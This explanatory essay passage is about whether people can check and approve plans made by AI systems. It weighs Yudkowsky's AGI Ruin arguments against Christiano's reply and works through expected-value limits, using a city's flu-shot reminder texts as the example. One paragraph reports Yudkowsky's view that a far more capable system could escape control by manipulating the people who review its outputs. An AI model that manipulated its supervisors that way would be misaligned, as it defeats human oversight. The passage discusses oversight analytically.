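Readers of Drexler's post raised a more basic question about how much people would decide. One had assumed that a person would approve each step, and another replied that AI systems would do most of the checking because people couldn't read that many instructions. A third calculated that picking one of eight finished plans gives the system three bits of information, since 2³ is 8, and that picking one of four billion gives only 32. A detailed plan contains many thousands of bits, so people would settle the broad direction and nearly all the details would come from the systems that generated the plans.

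### Plans that people could not have made

All these restrictions work best on plans that people already understand fairly well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that such plans cannot do what people most need from advanced AI. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do at least most things people can do. Two of these reasons concern checking an AI system's output.

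People cannot tell by inspecting an output whether its effects will be good, because it acts through the real world, which is huge and which people only partly know.

The second applies to what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, an action strong enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AGI. If people could do this now, they wouldn't need the AGI. An AGI that finds a way must be using something people don't know, so they can't work out everything that will follow. If people could foresee all the effects of an AI system's plans, the system would be much weaker than people in that field.

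His example is an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century could have studied an accurate design for one and still not understood why the air came out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics nobody knew then.

The argument gives strong reason to doubt that people could approve such a plan by predicting each step. The restrictions also have the drawback that the argument implies. A rule that allows only steps with good records excludes anything new, and the city can avoid forecasting how its patients will respond only by taking two years to text them.

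The second point is too strong, though, because people can sometimes check a plan they couldn't have found. They may be unable to find it only because there are too many possibilities to search. An AI system that schedules thousands of vaccine deliveries might find an arrangement that no person would have found, and a person could still confirm that no van has to be in two places at once.

Paul Christiano made a broader version of this reply in 2022. He called the claim that people couldn't verify such work probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in almost every field of research and development, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. He also rejected the focus on a single pivotal act, arguing that AI systems could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, such as contributing to alignment research.

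Christiano is right that checking is easier than inventing in much of engineering, but engineers usually check an idea by trying it. The owner of a thirteenth-century castle could have found out what an air conditioner does by running one in a spare room. Before a trial, checking an idea can be only a little easier than inventing it. For example, Microsoft's teams usually could not tell which of their own ideas would work until they tested them.

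So his reply holds best for plans that people can test without much harm. Alignment research is a harder case. Bowkis and colleagues argue that many of its tasks have no clear criteria of success. Yudkowsky's essay is mostly about actions that nobody can try twice, because a failure would kill the people who might have learned from it.

### Limiting what can go wrong

People rely on actions they can't fully foresee, as long as they know how bad the result could be. A chess beginner can play a move a grandmaster recommends without understanding it, because at worst she loses a game. The city can treat its texts the same way.

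Suppose an extra flu shot is worth $20 to the city. The texts cost $1,000 and will either produce 2,000 extra shots, worth $40,000, or do nothing. If *p* is the chance that they work, the city should send them whenever

*p* × $40,000 > $1,000

which means whenever *p* is above 2.5%. Whether the judge says 30% or 70% makes no difference. Drexler's budgets and deadlines serve this purpose, and a judge can check some limits before the plan starts. If the messaging account holds $1,000 and can send only one approved sentence to the numbers on the list, both facts are true or false today.

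Spending and message length are easy to cap, but it is harder to ensure that a badly worded text does not start a rumour that the vaccine is dangerous. Yudkowsky would add that limits fail against a system much cleverer than the people who set them. He thinks such a system could probably escape control just by producing outputs that people look at, since it could manipulate them. That claim is about future systems far more capable than people, so it gives no reason to worry about a fixed reminder text. It matters much more for an AI system that talks to its supervisors while they decide.

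When the possible harm is large, the judge needs a much more precise forecast. Suppose a badly worded text could start a vaccine scare that would cost the city $10 million. With a 30% chance of working, the texts have an expected gain of $12,000 − $1,000, or $11,000. They are worth sending only if the chance of a scare is below $11,000 / $10,000,000, which is about one in 900. By the rule of three, the city would need about 2,700 similar campaigns without a scare to be 95% confident that the chance is that low.
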